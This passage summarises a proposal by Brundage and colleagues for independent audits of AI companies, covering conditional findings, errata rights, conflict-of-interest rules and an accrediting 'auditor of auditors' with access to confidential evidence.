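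Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and the findings to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Companies would also get a structured chance to correct factual errors, but no influence over the conclusions. Mistakes that an auditor discovers after publication need a further rule. The auditor's contract could guarantee enough continued access to confirm a mistake, and the right to publish an erratum even if the company objects.

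Companies would often pay their auditors, so the proposal includes disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. Some of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could gain business from such a system. Not every author endorses every part of the proposal.

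Auditors will also make mistakes, and the public could not check their confidential evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees accounting firms, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would also need to see the confidential evidence, because otherwise only the company and the auditor could discover a mistake in the audit, and both might prefer to keep quiet about it.
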